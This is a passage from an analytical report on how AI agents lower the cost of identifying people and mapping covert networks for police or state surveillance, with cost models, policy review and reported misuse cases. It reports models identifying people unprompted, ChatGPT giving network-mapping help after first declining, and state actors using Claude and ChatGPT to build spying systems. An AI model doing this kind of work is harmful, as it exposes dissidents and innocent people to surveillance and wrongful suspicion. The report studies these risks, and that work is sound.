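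With two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded in 79.2% of cases, the formula in 56.0%, and Claude 4.5 in 53.3%, though Claude 4.5's results varied widely between samples. The formula allowed dates to differ by 14 days. When it allowed 21, the amount by which the researchers had shifted them, it succeeded in 60.2% of cases. With eight ratings, GPT-5 and the formula both succeeded about 99% of the time.

The better agent was therefore more accurate only when the records were sparse. But it received general instructions to compare films, scores and dates, and could write its own code, so no specialist had to design a formula. A police force without a data scientist might benefit from this even where the agent is no more accurate.

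InferLink measures whether an agent identifies people when nobody has asked it to, which the other studies do not. Each test contains two tables of ten records, with exactly one person in both. In one version, the user asks an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 still identified the shared person in 70–80% of cases, and GPT-5 in 0–25%. An analyst who asked an agent only to summarise call records might receive names she had no authority to look for. However, the tables are much tidier than real evidence, and a match always exists.

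Ko and colleagues also tested agents on messier material, including old search-engine logs. They selected 40 users whose searches repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and an agent with web access named ten people whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. They also gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations from no more than 12 people, with names and email addresses masked. The agent correctly identified one of those people. Most of the conversations contained too few clues to narrow the search to one person.

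AutoProfiler shows how much an agent can learn about someone without knowing their name. Du and colleagues ran it on 250 very active Reddit users and collected an average of 86 personal details about each. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 details and agreed with every high-confidence one. They did not know who the users were, so they could only check whether the details fitted the posts.

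They then searched LinkedIn by hand for the ten users who seemed easiest to identify. The details narrowed the search to between one and five profiles per user, but the researchers could not independently confirm that any of these was the right person. In another test, users with fewer than 300 comments still had an average of 88 possible matches, compared with 10 for users with more than 800. The 92% in the table is for some of the most-followed people on Twitter, and GPT-4 had been told that it was looking for somebody famous.

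In Du and colleagues' comparison with human work, AutoProfiler took about 30 seconds and $0.59 to profile a Twitter user, while a person took about an hour, which would cost $30 at the wage they assumed. They based the hour on their own experience of doing the task and did not test outside investigators. The hour also covers only compiling a profile, and an investigator would still have to find and verify the person the profile describes.

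Writing style could help identify people when their messages contain no personal details. The agent that Zhang and Zhang built combines measurements such as sentence length and vocabulary with a language model's judgement. In one test, it had 500 earlier articles by a suspected author and had to pick out that author's work from a set in which half the articles were by other people. It scored 0.827 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.674 with only ten earlier articles, and to 0.363 with the larger samples but ten possible authors.

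Without a suspect, the agent did far worse. It ranked the true author first in 7.8% of cases when it could use a database of earlier articles, and never when it had to find candidates on the web. Style therefore seems more useful for checking a suspect than for finding one. The study did not test phone messages, which are much shorter than news articles, though a seized phone may hold hundreds from the same contact.

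Stronger models have since replaced the ones used in all four studies. Current agents probably identify more people than these figures suggest, particularly where the older models overlooked clues in the text, but they cannot recover clues that the text does not contain.

### Identifying people is only part of the task

Suppose an agent correctly identifies all forty contacts in the arrested man's phone, which would be a perfect score in any of these studies. Only five of the contacts are forgers, so if the investigator treated all forty as suspects, her precision would be 12.5% and her recall 25%. She would still have to work out which contacts belong to the network, which members are missing from the phone, and who works with whom.

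None of the four identification studies tested whether a system could find the ties between the people it identified. Finding ties seems to be a separate difficulty, since every model in Semenov and Dorofeev's tests failed to work out who had met at a venue.

Errors also build up from one stage to the next. A tie in the graph is correct only if the system has classified the relationship correctly and identified both people. If each of these three judgements is right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 73% of the ties will be correct. In practice the errors would cluster, because misidentifying one person makes all of that person's ties wrong. If the system misidentified a courier who deals with twelve forgers, it would connect all twelve to an innocent stranger, who would then look like the centre of the network.

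A correct identification can help just as much, because it can make link prediction useful even when the investigator has only one phone. If an agent established that "Mirek football" is the "M.K." in an old case file, she could add his known associates to the graph. Some of them might also be in the phone under other names, and any two who are would then have both Mirek and the arrested man as shared contacts.

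## What a reconstruction costs with and without agents

Before AI agents existed, Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what American federal agents would spend to secretly follow a suspect's car, with methods ranging from a team of five cars to a phone company's location records. They put an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour, including benefits, and added fuel, fees and the time needed to install devices. The table gives their figures for 28 days of continuous tracking.

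| Method | Total cost | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $184,800 | $275 |
| Five agents on foot | $168,000 | $250 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105 |
| GPS device attached to the car | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location records, cheapest company | $30 | $0.04 |

The five cars cost 770 times as much as the GPS device, which takes only four hours of agents' time, two to install and two to remove. The lowest figure is less meaningful because it depends on one company's fees. Sprint charged the police $30 a month to locate a phone, while T-Mobile charged $100 a day, or $2,800 for the same 28 days.

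Savings this large let the police follow more people. When the US Supreme Court ruled against warrantless GPS tracking in 2012, the FBI had about 3,000 tracking devices in use. Following 3,000 people with five agents each would have taken 15,000 agents working around the clock, and the bureau had fewer than 14,000.

Bankston and Soltani left out the cost of equipment and the cost of reviewing the information afterwards, where AI agents could save the most.

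### The tenfold rule

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant for anything that counts as a search. Bankston and Soltani propose that a new way of tracking people should count as a search if it costs a tenth or less of what the previous technology cost. They build on law professor Harry Surden's argument that high costs protect privacy much as a legal right does. He thinks lawmakers should replace that protection when technology removes the cost.

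The rule's result for the same device depends on how long the police use it. On Bankston and Soltani's assumptions, following a beeper costs $105 an hour plus $200 for installation and removal, while the GPS device costs $240 however short the job. The beeper costs six times as much as GPS for a twelve-hour job, and reaches ten times as much only after about 21 hours. One-off costs cause a similar problem in pricing a reconstruction.

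The main objection to a test based on cost is that it penalises efficiency. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, Ric Simmons argues in *Smart Surveillance* that demanding the most legal protection against the cheapest methods discourages the searches that achieve the most for the money. He wants courts to weigh the security gained against the privacy lost, using evidence such as how often a method finds a crime and how intrusive people consider it.

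Bankston and Soltani had already replied to a similar criticism. They welcome more efficient policing but think that a sudden, very large increase in police power needs new legal limits. Their reply explains why cost matters, but it does not answer Simmons's point about results. The rule would apply equally to a method that is ten times cheaper whether it names fewer innocent people or more.

American courts consider cost but have not adopted the rule. *Emerging Principles of Fourth Amendment Privacy* (Tokson, 2020) argues that three factors influence almost every Supreme Court decision about what counts as a search: cost, how intimate the information is, and how much of it the police collect. Cost alone does not decide whether something is a search. Shining a flashlight into a car does not count as a search even though it takes little police time, and searching an office does even though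 it takes many hours.

The latest example is the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), in which police found a bank robbery suspect through Google's records of which phones had been nearby. The majority recalled that following someone for a long time used to be "difficult and costly", and that phone records now make it easy and cheap. But it set no numerical threshold and treated access to even two hours of location data as a search. The tenfold rule remains a proposal, but it is a convenient benchmark for AI agents.

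### A cost ratio for reconstruction

Comparing costs is fair only if the results are equally good, so suppose that an investigator reaches the same recall and precision with agents as without them. Let F be the cost of access, such as an arrest or a court order, and N the number of people she examines. Without agents, human work on each person costs h. With them, the agent costs a per person, and a human spends v per person checking its work. The cost without agents, divided by the cost with them, is

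(F + N·h) / (F + N·(a + v)).

F appears in both halves because an agent does not make the arrest or sign the warrant.

These figures are illustrative. The investigator examines 60 people, the 40 contacts in the phone and 20 others who came up along the way. Without agents, examining each person takes 12 hours at $50 an hour, so h is $600. An agent costs $4 per person, the most that Lermen and colleagues paid per profile to identify anonymous accounts. An officer then spends 72 minutes checking each result, so v is $60.

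If the police already hold the records and access costs nothing, the work costs $36,000 without agents and $3,840 with them, a ratio of 9.4. If access costs $20,000, the totals are $56,000 and $23,840, and the ratio drops to 2.3, even though the agent's quality and price haven't changed. If access is free and nobody checks the same agent's work, the ratio is 150.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

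| Assumption | Ratio if access is free | Ratio if access costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 9.4 | 2.3 |
| Agent costs nothing | 10 | 2.4 |
| Agent costs $40 per person | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| Human work costs $300 per person | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Human work costs $1,200 per person | 18.8 | 3.9 |
| Checking costs $30 per person | 17.6 | 2.5 |
| Checking costs $300 per person | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| No checking | 150 | 2.8 |

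The price of the agent hardly matters as long as a human checks its work, because the checking already costs fifteen times as much as the agent. When access is free, the savings depend mostly on how much human work the agent replaces and how much checking it requires. When access costs $20,000, no improvement in agents could reduce the total cost by more than a factor of 2.8, because the investigator would still have to pay for access.

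Rearranging the formula gives the condition for a tenfold saving:

F ≤ N·[h − 10·(a + v)] / 9.

With the original figures, the right-hand side is negative because ten times $64 is more than $600, so the saving would be less than tenfold even if access were free. If checking cost $30 per person, the saving would reach tenfold as long as access cost at most about $1,700, or $29 for each person examined.

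### Replacing the assumptions with evidence

Published evidence supports only some of these figures. The $50 hourly rate comes from Bankston and Soltani's data on federal pay from around 2013, but no study has measured how long an investigator needs per person to reconstruct a covert network. The nearest evidence is Du and colleagues' rough estimate that agents compile a profile about 51 times more cheaply than a human does, which excludes the cost of checking.

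The estimate of the agent's price is better supported, although Lermen and colleagues paid for a narrower task than reading a seized phone. Harder tasks, such as some of Semenov and Dorofeev's, might need much longer runs. Even so, a tenfold error in the agent's price would matter less than a fivefold error in the cost of checking.

The cost of checking is the least certain. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's publications, includes a November 2026 test of six models on the group's own work tasks. None met the group's standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the strongest models available. This is a reason to expect that careful users will still need to check, though the tasks were not police investigations and the test does not show how long checking takes.

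Bankston and Soltani's figures for the cost of a month of tracking run from $30 to $184,800. Using these as the cost of access, with the other assumptions unchanged, gives ratios of 9.3 and 1.2. If the cost of human work can also vary from $300 to $1,200 per person, and checking from $30 to $300, the ratio ranges from 1, where the agent saves nothing, to 35. A ratio of 35 requires almost free records, very laborious human work for the agent to replace, and very quick checks.

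This range is too wide to give a single figure for how much agents reduce the cost of reconstruction. It suggests that a surveiller who already holds the records could save a lot, while one who needs a new arrest or a month of physical surveillance will save little.

Requiring equal recall and precision may also overstate the agent's advantage. If the agent chose people less well and had to examine 120 to match the investigator's results from 60, the ratio with free access would fall from 9.4 to 4.7. If the agent could not match those results at any budget, the ratio would be undefined.

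### Falling AI prices

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest way to reach particular scores on tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

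The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of performance, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. Estimates also vary by test and method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 3.2-fold and 24.5-fold a year on two mathematics tests, and of 10-fold to 1,000-fold in a comparison across performance levels.

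If the 13-fold annual price drop applied to investigations, the $4 agent would cost about 31 cents a year later. With free access and $60 checks, the ratio would rise only from 9.4 to 9.9. Without checks, it would rise from 150 to about 1,950. Cheaper AI therefore benefits surveillers who skip the checks far more than those who do them, unless it also reduces the time people spend checking.

The rate may not apply neatly to reconstruction because, as Roodman and Bye warn, test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. The expense of an agent's web searches or paid access to records does not fall with the price of the model. A surveiller may also spend the savings on a stronger model or on several attempts per person, which could improve the results without lowering the bill.

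### False names in a large population

Cheaper examinations make it worthwhile for a surveiller to look at people who are less likely to be members. Suppose finding one more forger is worth $6,000 to the police. An examination that costs $600 is worthwhile only if the person has at least a 10% chance of being a forger. At $64, the threshold falls to about 1%, and at $4 it falls below 0.1%, so examining everybody in the neighbourhood could be worthwhile.

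Suppose a neighbourhood has 10,000 residents, of whom 20 are members of the network, and an agent flags 90% of members and 1% of everyone else. It finds 18 members but also flags about 100 non-members (1% of 9,980), so its precision is about 15%.

The same agent would do far better on the contacts in the arrested man's phone, where five out of forty are forgers. It would flag 4.5 forgers and 0.35 innocent people on average, for a precision of 93%. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, the share of forgers among the people examined. To reach 90% precision in the neighbourhood, the agent could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 5,000.

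Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020), in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, apply this reasoning to a whole population. An algorithm that is right about 99.9% of people would misjudge 10,000 in a population of 10 million, so they conclude that people, or other methods, would have to check the results. They were writing about programs that learn from examples of known terrorists, and they thought there were too few examples. An agent that reads messages need not learn that way, but the same base rates apply.

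They also warn that a program can be much more accurate on its training data than on the wider population. Even if a test had supported the 1% false-alarm rate, it could therefore be wrong in practice. Government watch lists contain many people who are not threats, which makes them less useful as a source of extra examples.

### Why cheap searches need more checking

Screening the neighbourhood at $4 a person costs $40,000 and produces about 118 names. Investigating every name in full, at $600 each, would cost another $70,700, most of it spent on innocent people.

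Suppose instead that an officer first spends $60 checking each name, and that the checks clear 90% of the innocent people and none of the members. The checks cost $7,100 and leave 28 names, which cost $16,800 to investigate. The police save about $46,800, and precision rises from 15% to 64%. The checks would have saved much less if the search had covered only the forty phone contacts, because the agent would have named few innocent people.

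If the agent's price fell 13-fold, screening everyone would cost about $3,100, and the $7,100 for checks would become the larger expense. The surveiller would have a strong reason to automate the checks too. A second agent could examine the 118 names for less than $500. If it had the same error rates as the first agent and its mistakes were unrelated, about 16 members and one innocent person would remain on the list.

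But two agents are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A forger's brother may call him every day, use the same nicknames and deliver parcels for him without knowing what is in them. An agent that mistakes the brother for an accomplice might do so again on a second reading, and a different agent with the same records might too. An officer, however, can learn something new by interviewing the brother. How far agents can replace human checks therefore depends on how much their errors overlap, and an evaluation would need to measure that as well as the error rate of a single agent.

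The savings from checking also depend on the police caring whom they investigate. A secret police force that wants to frighten a neighbourhood may consider 100 wrongful accusations harmless to its purpose, or even useful. It can skip both the checks and the full investigations and detain everyone the agent names. The harm to innocent people does not appear in the force's budget.

Rules that require human checking do not guarantee that it happens. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems used by authorities in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It identified several features that enabled authoritarian practices, including users' failure to follow the rules on human oversight, which made the oversight ineffective. If an officer approves each name in a few seconds, the labor cost of checking is close to zero.

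High costs used to restrain this kind of abuse. Tokson argues that elected officials are more likely to notice expensive surveillance, and that police with limited money tend to choose their most promising cases. He points to cheap video monitoring in England, where the crimes that cameras detected were often minor, such as loitering. Many interventions involved no crime, and police or guards removed homeless people or groups of teenagers from shopping areas.

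### Mapping many networks

Agents cut costs by a larger factor when one source of records covers many networks. Suppose $20,000 buys access to a database with records of ten networks, each with 60 people to examine. Mapping all ten costs $380,000 without agents and $58,400 with them, a ratio of 6.5, compared with 2.3 for a single network. With a hundred networks, the ratio is 9.0. As the cost of access is spread over more networks, the ratio approaches 9.4, which is what it would be if access were free.

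The number of people examined also grows. The table shows what a budget of $560,000 would cover in four situations, using the same illustrative costs as before. Where access is not free, the police pay $20,000 for each network.

| Situation | Networks mapped | People examined |
|---|---|---|
| No agents, access costs $20,000 | 10 | 600 |
| Agents with checks, access costs $20,000 | 23 | 1,380 |
| Agents with checks, free access | 145 | 8,700 |
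| Agents without checks, free access | 2,333 | about 140,000 |

No country is likely to have 2,333 forgery rings worth this effort, so a surveiller in the last situation would run out of serious targets long before running out of money. It could then turn to groups like the banned reading circle. Results would also get worse on average, because later searches would start with weaker evidence and lower base rates.

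With free access, checking 8,700 people at 72 minutes each would take 10,440 hours, about as many as four FBI agents work in a year. A police force could therefore limit its own searches by having few checkers, but only if it required a real check before anyone acted on a name.

### Warrants, seizures and informants

Agents leave the cost of obtaining evidence largely unchanged, and that cost differs greatly between surveillers. A police force that needs a warrant for each phone must get more warrants for every new branch of the network, while a government with direct access to the phone company's records may be able to obtain another person's call records at almost no extra cost.

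Legal authority can also become routine. A geofence warrant asks for data on every phone near a crime scene. Google received its first in 2016, and the Supreme Court notes that the company received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In the bank robbery case, the police began with anonymous data on 19 phones, asked for more detail on nine, and then obtained three names. Each request took little physical work, so requiring a warrant did not keep the number of warrants low.

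A company can make access harder again. In July 2025 Google moved this location history from its own servers to users' devices and told the court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for the data. Police may now need to seize a particular phone to get it, and for that they first need a suspect. This raises F in the cost ratio, and a better agent cannot reverse the increase.

The law may also make reconstruction harder. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that the justices did not decide whether a geofence warrant can ever be valid. The ruling could also affect other warrants that search a large database for an unknown suspect, such as requests for everyone who typed certain words into a search engine. A reconstruction that starts from a whole population would depend on such searches far more than one that starts from a single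 seized phone.

### A map is not a broken network

Even a nearly complete map may not let the police dismantle a network. In Operation Darknet, Brazilian federal police spent two years secretly watching a forum for child sexual abuse material on the dark web, where special software hides users' identities. *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation* (da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues, 2020) used the police data to build a network of the forum's 10,407 users, linking two users if one had viewed the other's posts.

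The police could see the accounts and the ties between them, but they did not know who the users were. They identified and arrested 182 people, fewer than 2% of the users. Identifying each user took a long time and depended on how well the person had hidden their identity, and the law limited how long the investigation could last. Mapping the network faster would not have removed either obstacle, although agents that identify people from their writing might have helped with some accounts.

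Of the 182, 170 belonged to a core of 766 users who shared material and viewed one another's posts. Their arrest shrank the connected core by 23%, about as much as removing the same number at random would have. Arresting the same number based on their position in the network would have shrunk it by 37%. Even with the best choices that da Cunha and colleagues tested, the police would have had to remove about 60% of the core to break it up completely.

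The operation did much better when measured by views. Eight of the ten users whose posts drew the most views were arrested, and the 182 people arrested accounted for 58% of all views. The police had prioritized users who seemed to be abusing children in person, then those who shared the most, and they rescued at least six children. They did not need to split the network into pieces to do any of this.

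The 58% would hold only if other users carried on as before, but they might post more to fill the gap. A court order shut down the whole forum after the investigation, though da Cunha and colleagues note that users often move between forums.

How easily a network breaks apart also depends on its structure and on what counts as a tie. The Brazilian police intelligence network that Requião da Cunha and Gonçalves studied would break apart after losing only 2% of its people. The forum's core was much denser, partly because its ties came from viewing posts, which takes little effort. Removing a forger who is the only link between a printer and his customers could do far more damage than removing one of several hundred people who view the same posts.

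The cost of acting on a map can also exceed the savings from using agents to draw it. In the illustrative case where access costs $20,000, agents reduce the cost of the reconstruction from $56,000 to $23,840, a factor of 2.3. If the police then spend $10,000 on each of eighteen arrests, the whole operation costs $236,000 without agents and $203,840 with them, a factor of only 1.2.

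## Documented uses, developers' rules and existing tests

People conducting surveillance already use language models for some of the work covered in the cost estimates. Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which can inspect suspicious accounts and publish some of their findings. These findings cover only misuse the companies detected on their own models, and Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel rather than typical, so the published cases don't show how common this kind of surveillance is.

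### Cases from OpenAI and Anthropic

In February 2025, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users were probably in China. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), the users had ChatGPT write sales pitches and debug code for a tool that would read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, partly to find calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. They also had it proofread claims that their findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

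OpenAI could read the pitches and the code but could not verify the claims. It never saw the tool running on OpenAI's models. The code usually called a small version of Llama, which Meta lets anyone download, so OpenAI could not see whether anyone ran the code. The case confirms that someone was building a protest-monitoring tool with ChatGPT's help, but not that the tool ever identified a protester.

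OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes similar cases from later that year. One user, probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people linked to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. Another asked ChatGPT to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia, a small network reconstruction task. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include the organisers' names. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of individuals rather than institutions that had adopted its models.

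Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes cases that go much further. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) summarises several of the surveillance cases. In Mali, a consultant to the national security authorities used Claude, Anthropic's model, to build a system that collects data from the country's mobile operators. Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026) puts its scale at 25 million phones. The system could compile a dossier on any phone number without a warrant and recognise a speaker's voice after they changed SIM cards. Someone with such a system hardly needs a first capture, because the operators' records already contain the calls between members.

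Another case more closely resembles the stages of a reconstruction. A China-linked group used Claude to search more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels for Uyghurs in Syria whom it could pressure or pay to report on armed Uyghur groups. An operator who did not speak Arabic then used Claude to write to them in Syrian Arabic and to exploit their money problems, separated families and relatives still in Xinjiang. Until now, this kind of capture usually required someone who spoke the target's language. Basu does not say how many people agreed to inform.

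The evidence is strongest where a company saw a system in use, and weakest where it saw only plans.

| Case | Work done with the model | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Protest-monitoring tool | Debugging code, writing pitches | OpenAI could not see whether anyone ran it |
| Warnings of Uyghur travel | Writing a proposal | OpenAI could not confirm that the tool existed |
| Spying platform for Iran and the Persian Gulf | Building the platform | Anthropic banned the account before the platform was operational |
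| Search for informers in Syria | Sifting chat groups, writing messages | Operators contacted people |
| Mali's phone system | Building the system | The government deployed it with other models |

Anthropic also found that a single Chinese office gathering intelligence on religious affairs had replaced "many teams of analysts" and produces thousands of investigations a month. That suggests a large saving in labour, but also very little checking. At the 72 minutes per person in the earlier example, checking 3,000 investigations would take 3,600 hours a month, the work of more than twenty full-time officers. Unless the office is large, its staff must either check much faster or count something small as an investigation, such as a search on one name.

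Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target. A government can target the same minority as before but investigate many more of its members.

### Police, immigration and intelligence agencies

Much less is public about surveillers who build their own systems or buy them under contract. In November 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, by the campaign group Privacy International, concluded that intelligence agencies' AI "can likely" map relationships, track movement and identify targets. It based this on leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements. Former heads of the CIA and MI6 have confirmed that their agencies use AI for tasks such as summarising material and finding key information in large amounts of data. It is plausible that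 agencies also use it to map relationships, but this is an inference.

This is plausible partly because agencies attempted something similar before modern language models. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) describes how SKYNET, a US National Security Agency program, analysed the communication records of 55 million people to estimate how likely each was to have links to terrorism. The agency used it in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

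The police and immigration examples mostly involve screening individuals or matching faces. In early 2025, US officials reportedly used AI to review the social media accounts of student visa holders, in a programme called "Catch and Revoke". Immigration and Customs Enforcement had earlier searched driver's licence databases with facial recognition to find undocumented immigrants. Facial recognition has also led American police to arrest the wrong man. A surveiller could add these results to a network graph, but a matched face or flagged post does not show who works with whom.

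These cases confirm that states use language models to read messages, pick targets and build surveillance software. None shows an agent correctly working out the rest of a covert network from one captured phone. Vendors' claims deserve particular caution, because sales pitches made the protest-monitoring tool sound finished when OpenAI could confirm only that people were working on it.

### What the developers forbid

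Anthropic's *Usage Policy* comes closest to describing and banning network reconstruction. It prohibits customers from tracking people without their consent by monitoring their "communications, or associations", including through "analysis of previously collected data", so the ban would cover data from a phone that police have already seized. It also prohibits using Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, which is the purpose of methods that choose the next person to examine. A detective using an ordinary account would violate these rules even with a warrant.

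Anthropic's usage policy forbids identifying the people behind anonymous accounts in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them, which leaves room for research with other purposes. It also permits journalism, as well as legal research by police and courts. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the version that took effect on 12 November draws partly on surveillance the company had observed over the past year.

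Anthropic may adapt its restrictions to a government customer's public mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Whether police can use Claude to map a network may therefore depend on a contract the public cannot read.

OpenAI puts more weight on who is asking. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid any national security, intelligence or law enforcement use that the company has not reviewed and approved. No customer may monitor or profile people's private information without authorisation, or predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personal traits. An approved police force might be able to map the forgers' network if a human reviews any decision that affects someone's rights. OpenAI's principles for government partnerships also rule out mass domestic surveillance. Screening a neighbourhood of 10,000 people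 might count as "mass", though a search that starts from one phone presumably would not.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent", but allows Google to make exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

All three companies therefore forbid covert surveillance, with exceptions. Separately, developers test models before release for certain abilities, called tracked capabilities. Their safety frameworks describe these tests and set thresholds above which a model needs stronger safeguards. The 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had thresholds for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons and automating AI research, but none for surveillance.

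The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes a similar approach. Signatories that develop the most capable models must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Surveillance is not among them, but these signatories must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so a developer could add surveillance without a change to the code.

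Usage policies also have a practical weakness because someone banned for surveillance can switch to another model. Klein said Anthropic had seen this happen when its safeguards or bans caused too much friction. Mali's government ended up running its platform on its own machines with other models, where Anthropic's rules do not apply.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US military disagreed over who decides which government uses of AI are acceptable. Anthropic wanted the contract they were negotiating to forbid domestic spying and autonomous weapons. The Intercept (2026) reports that the talks collapsed over these two points, and that President Trump then ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's tools within six months.

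OpenAI said its own agreement with the Pentagon also ruled out mass domestic surveillance. Fortune (2026) reported an OpenAI researcher's account that the contract did not cover intelligence work under Title 50, the part of US law that generally governs the CIA and the National Security Agency. After protests, OpenAI said it had added wording that, "consistent with applicable laws", bars anyone from intentionally using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised the "applicable laws" phrase, pointing out that the government has its own view of what is consistent with the law.

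One side of this argument holds that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to use lawful powers, while the other holds that a company may refuse to supply a tool for purposes it considers dangerous. The phrase about applicable laws matters more as surveillance becomes cheaper. If the law relies partly on high costs to protect privacy, as supporters of the tenfold cost rule believe, a contract that permits every lawful use will permit more surveillance each time costs fall.

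### Tests of whether models will help

Most existing surveillance-related tests measure whether a model agrees to a request. Between March and May 2026, Hussain and Vincent gave ChatGPT 55 plainly worded requests for help with surveillance, sorted into seven categories. They used its free public website without logging in. They counted an answer as help if it contained substantive guidance, such as working code, a system design or a procedure.

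ChatGPT helped with 33 of the 55 requests, or 60%. The table groups three of the categories together.

| Type of request | Requests | Helped |
|---|---|---|
| Planning cameras, sensors and other equipment | 7 | 6 |
| Targeting individuals, writing surveillance code or inferring private traits | 26 | 17 |
| Disinformation and censorship | 11 | 4 |
| Automated monitoring with little human review | 7 | 2 |
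| Combinations of the above | 4 | 4 |

Some of this help was close to network reconstruction. In one case, ChatGPT wrote a program to silently record a chat group's messages, extract the names in them, graph the ties and rank the ten most influential accounts. In another, it declined to explain how to identify political dissidents but then described how a government could combine camera, phone and social media data to find protest organisers and map their networks. A test that checked only for a refusal would have scored that answer as safe.

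The 60% does not measure how often ChatGPT helps people carry out surveillance, because Hussain and Vincent refined their requests by trial and error to see what kinds of help were possible. Some requests, such as one for a large facial recognition system, could have come from an engineer with a lawful contract. The researchers submitted each request only once. One person judged the answers, and two language models that judged the same answers mostly agreed.

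The result also depends on the scoring method. HarmBench, an automated classifier, rated 57% of the answers as harmful. StrongREJECT, which also measures how specific and convincing an answer is, scored them 35 out of 100 on average. Many of the answers rated as harmful may therefore have been somewhat vague or unconvincing.

Hussain and Vincent describe two broader tests that include surveillance. *SocialHarmBench* has 585 requests about 34 countries in seven areas, including surveillance and monitoring. Automated classifiers score the answers. The benchmark excludes requests that could plausibly be innocent, so that the intent is clear. This makes the scores easier to interpret but leaves out most of the steps in a reconstruction. An agent might need to work out which contact uses a certain nickname, or list everybody who attended the same three meetings, and neither request looks harmful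 by itself.

Anthropic encountered this problem in a different setting, when a Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods for military customers through other countries. Anthropic found the case hard to detect because each request for a quote or a list of suppliers seemed mundane, and the harm was visible only from the whole series.

The "Dictatorship Eval", published by Andrew Hall in April 2026, tests authoritarian requests more generally. Its tasks include mass surveillance, repression and the targeted abuse of individuals. Some are direct requests, while others are part of a programming job. The programming tasks are probably more realistic for this topic, since the consultant in Mali needed software and had no reason to ask Claude whether it would help to monitor a population.

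### Willingness, ability and uplift

A model can comply with a request to map a network and still do it badly. Suppose a model names ten suspects for an investigator, and only three of them are among the twenty forgers. A compliance test would record a success, but the model's recall is 15% and its precision is 30%. If an analyst with ordinary software reaches 60% recall at better precision, the model provides no uplift and might waste weeks of police time.

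Now suppose another model always refuses requests from the public. Its compliance score is zero, but a police force with a special contract might get 80% recall from the same model. A compliance test measures a company's safeguards for one type of user at one time, not what the model could do for an approved government or anyone else with access without those safeguards.

The gap between willingness and ability is not just hypothetical, as the failures in Semenov and Dorofeev's simulated city showed.

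Hussain and Vincent did not measure uplift, and they accept that much of what ChatGPT told them is probably available in manuals and forums. They argue that ChatGPT helps mainly by gathering this scattered information, adapting it to the user's situation and answering follow-up questions. They suggest testing this against an ordinary web search. They expect little benefit for a skilled surveillance engineer and more for an unskilled person or a state with limited technical capacity.

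The misuse reports provide evidence about uplift, but they include no controlled comparison. Anthropic looks for gains in speed, scale and depth, and tries to judge how much more harm an actor caused with AI than it could have without it. In the Mali case, that means imagining what the consultant would have achieved without Claude. He might have needed a team of engineers, or bought a similar system from a surveillance company.

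Anthropic has also begun to test ability more directly, using simulated intelligence tasks that include "finding where people are based on fragmentary information". It reports that models are making consistent progress on them. These tasks are the closest a developer has come to evaluating part of a reconstruction as a danger in itself. However, a model's ability to locate a person could differ from its ability to work out whom that person knows.

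### Should network reconstruction count as a dangerous capability?

The first argument for the label is scale. A secret police force has always been able to map a dissident group if it had enough analysts. If a single consultant can build a system that covers 25 million phones, the shortage of analysts protects far fewer people.

The harm is also hard to reverse. Even if a company closes an account or a court excludes evidence, a secret police force that has identified the members of an underground church still knows who they are. Reconstruction differs in this respect from many other kinds of misuse, because those doing the surveillance need to succeed only once and can keep the list for years.

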